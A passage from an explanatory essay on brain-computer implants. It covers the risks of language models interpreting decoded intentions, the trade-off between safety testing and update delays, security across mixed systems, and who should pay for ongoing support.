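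A language model could help someone whose implant detects only a vague intention. But Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov point out that the model would be interpreting what the decoder had already interpreted. A pattern associated with frustration, for instance, could mean that the user needs help, wants to change tasks or is in pain. The decoder might reduce a complicated feeling to "negative", and the language model might turn that into a polite request the user never intended. They call this "agency erosion in translation".

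Proposed safeguards include making the model's interpretations more transparent, obtaining fuller informed consent and protecting the user's agency. Certification would test models for bias, and companies could try out systems under supervision before releasing them. These measures could make a mediator safer, but they don't remove the objection that it adds another intermediary. If one company's model mediated for every user, that model would also be a central AI network.

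A mediator makes most sense where the user has no better option, or where its task is narrow. For example, a small model on Clara's own computer could warn her before an app sent her recordings elsewhere, without having to decide what she meant. If a language model did have to interpret her, it could offer several meanings and let her choose, though this would slow the conversation.

### What independence would cost

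These protections can slow down improvements. Suppose an update would cut a user's word error rate from 2% to 1%, but checking it on several implants and computers takes an extra 90 days. Someone who says 5,000 words a day would have 4,500 more wrong words because of the delay. A faulty update that raised the error rate from 2% to 20% for one day would cause 900 extra errors. Delay can therefore do more harm than the fault it prevents, although a day of garbled speech is much worse if the user needs an ambulance that day. Letting users return to the previous version immediately would make faster updates less risky.

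Security is also harder when users have different computers, decoders and AI systems. Each connection gives an attacker another way in, and some people will forget to install fixes. Implant makers could limit the risk by letting outside software read decoded text but not change the implant's settings. A rival's decoder would need wider access, so it should have to pass stricter tests.

Patients or their insurers would probably pay for much of this. In the earlier example, the shared support fund alone added $20,000 per user, nearly half the lowest price quoted for China's NEO implant and its surgery. The Open Knowledge Foundation also wants developers to be liable for harm regardless of intent, which would help injured users but raise insurance costs. Badly designed rules might therefore drive out start-ups and leave users with fewer makers to choose from.

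Someone who can't speak may reasonably prefer an implant without guaranteed support to no implant. Public money could pay for support after small medical trials, so that its cost doesn't prevent the trials. Companies that sell brain links to healthy people should have to pay the full cost of support themselves, because their customers can safely wait until they do.
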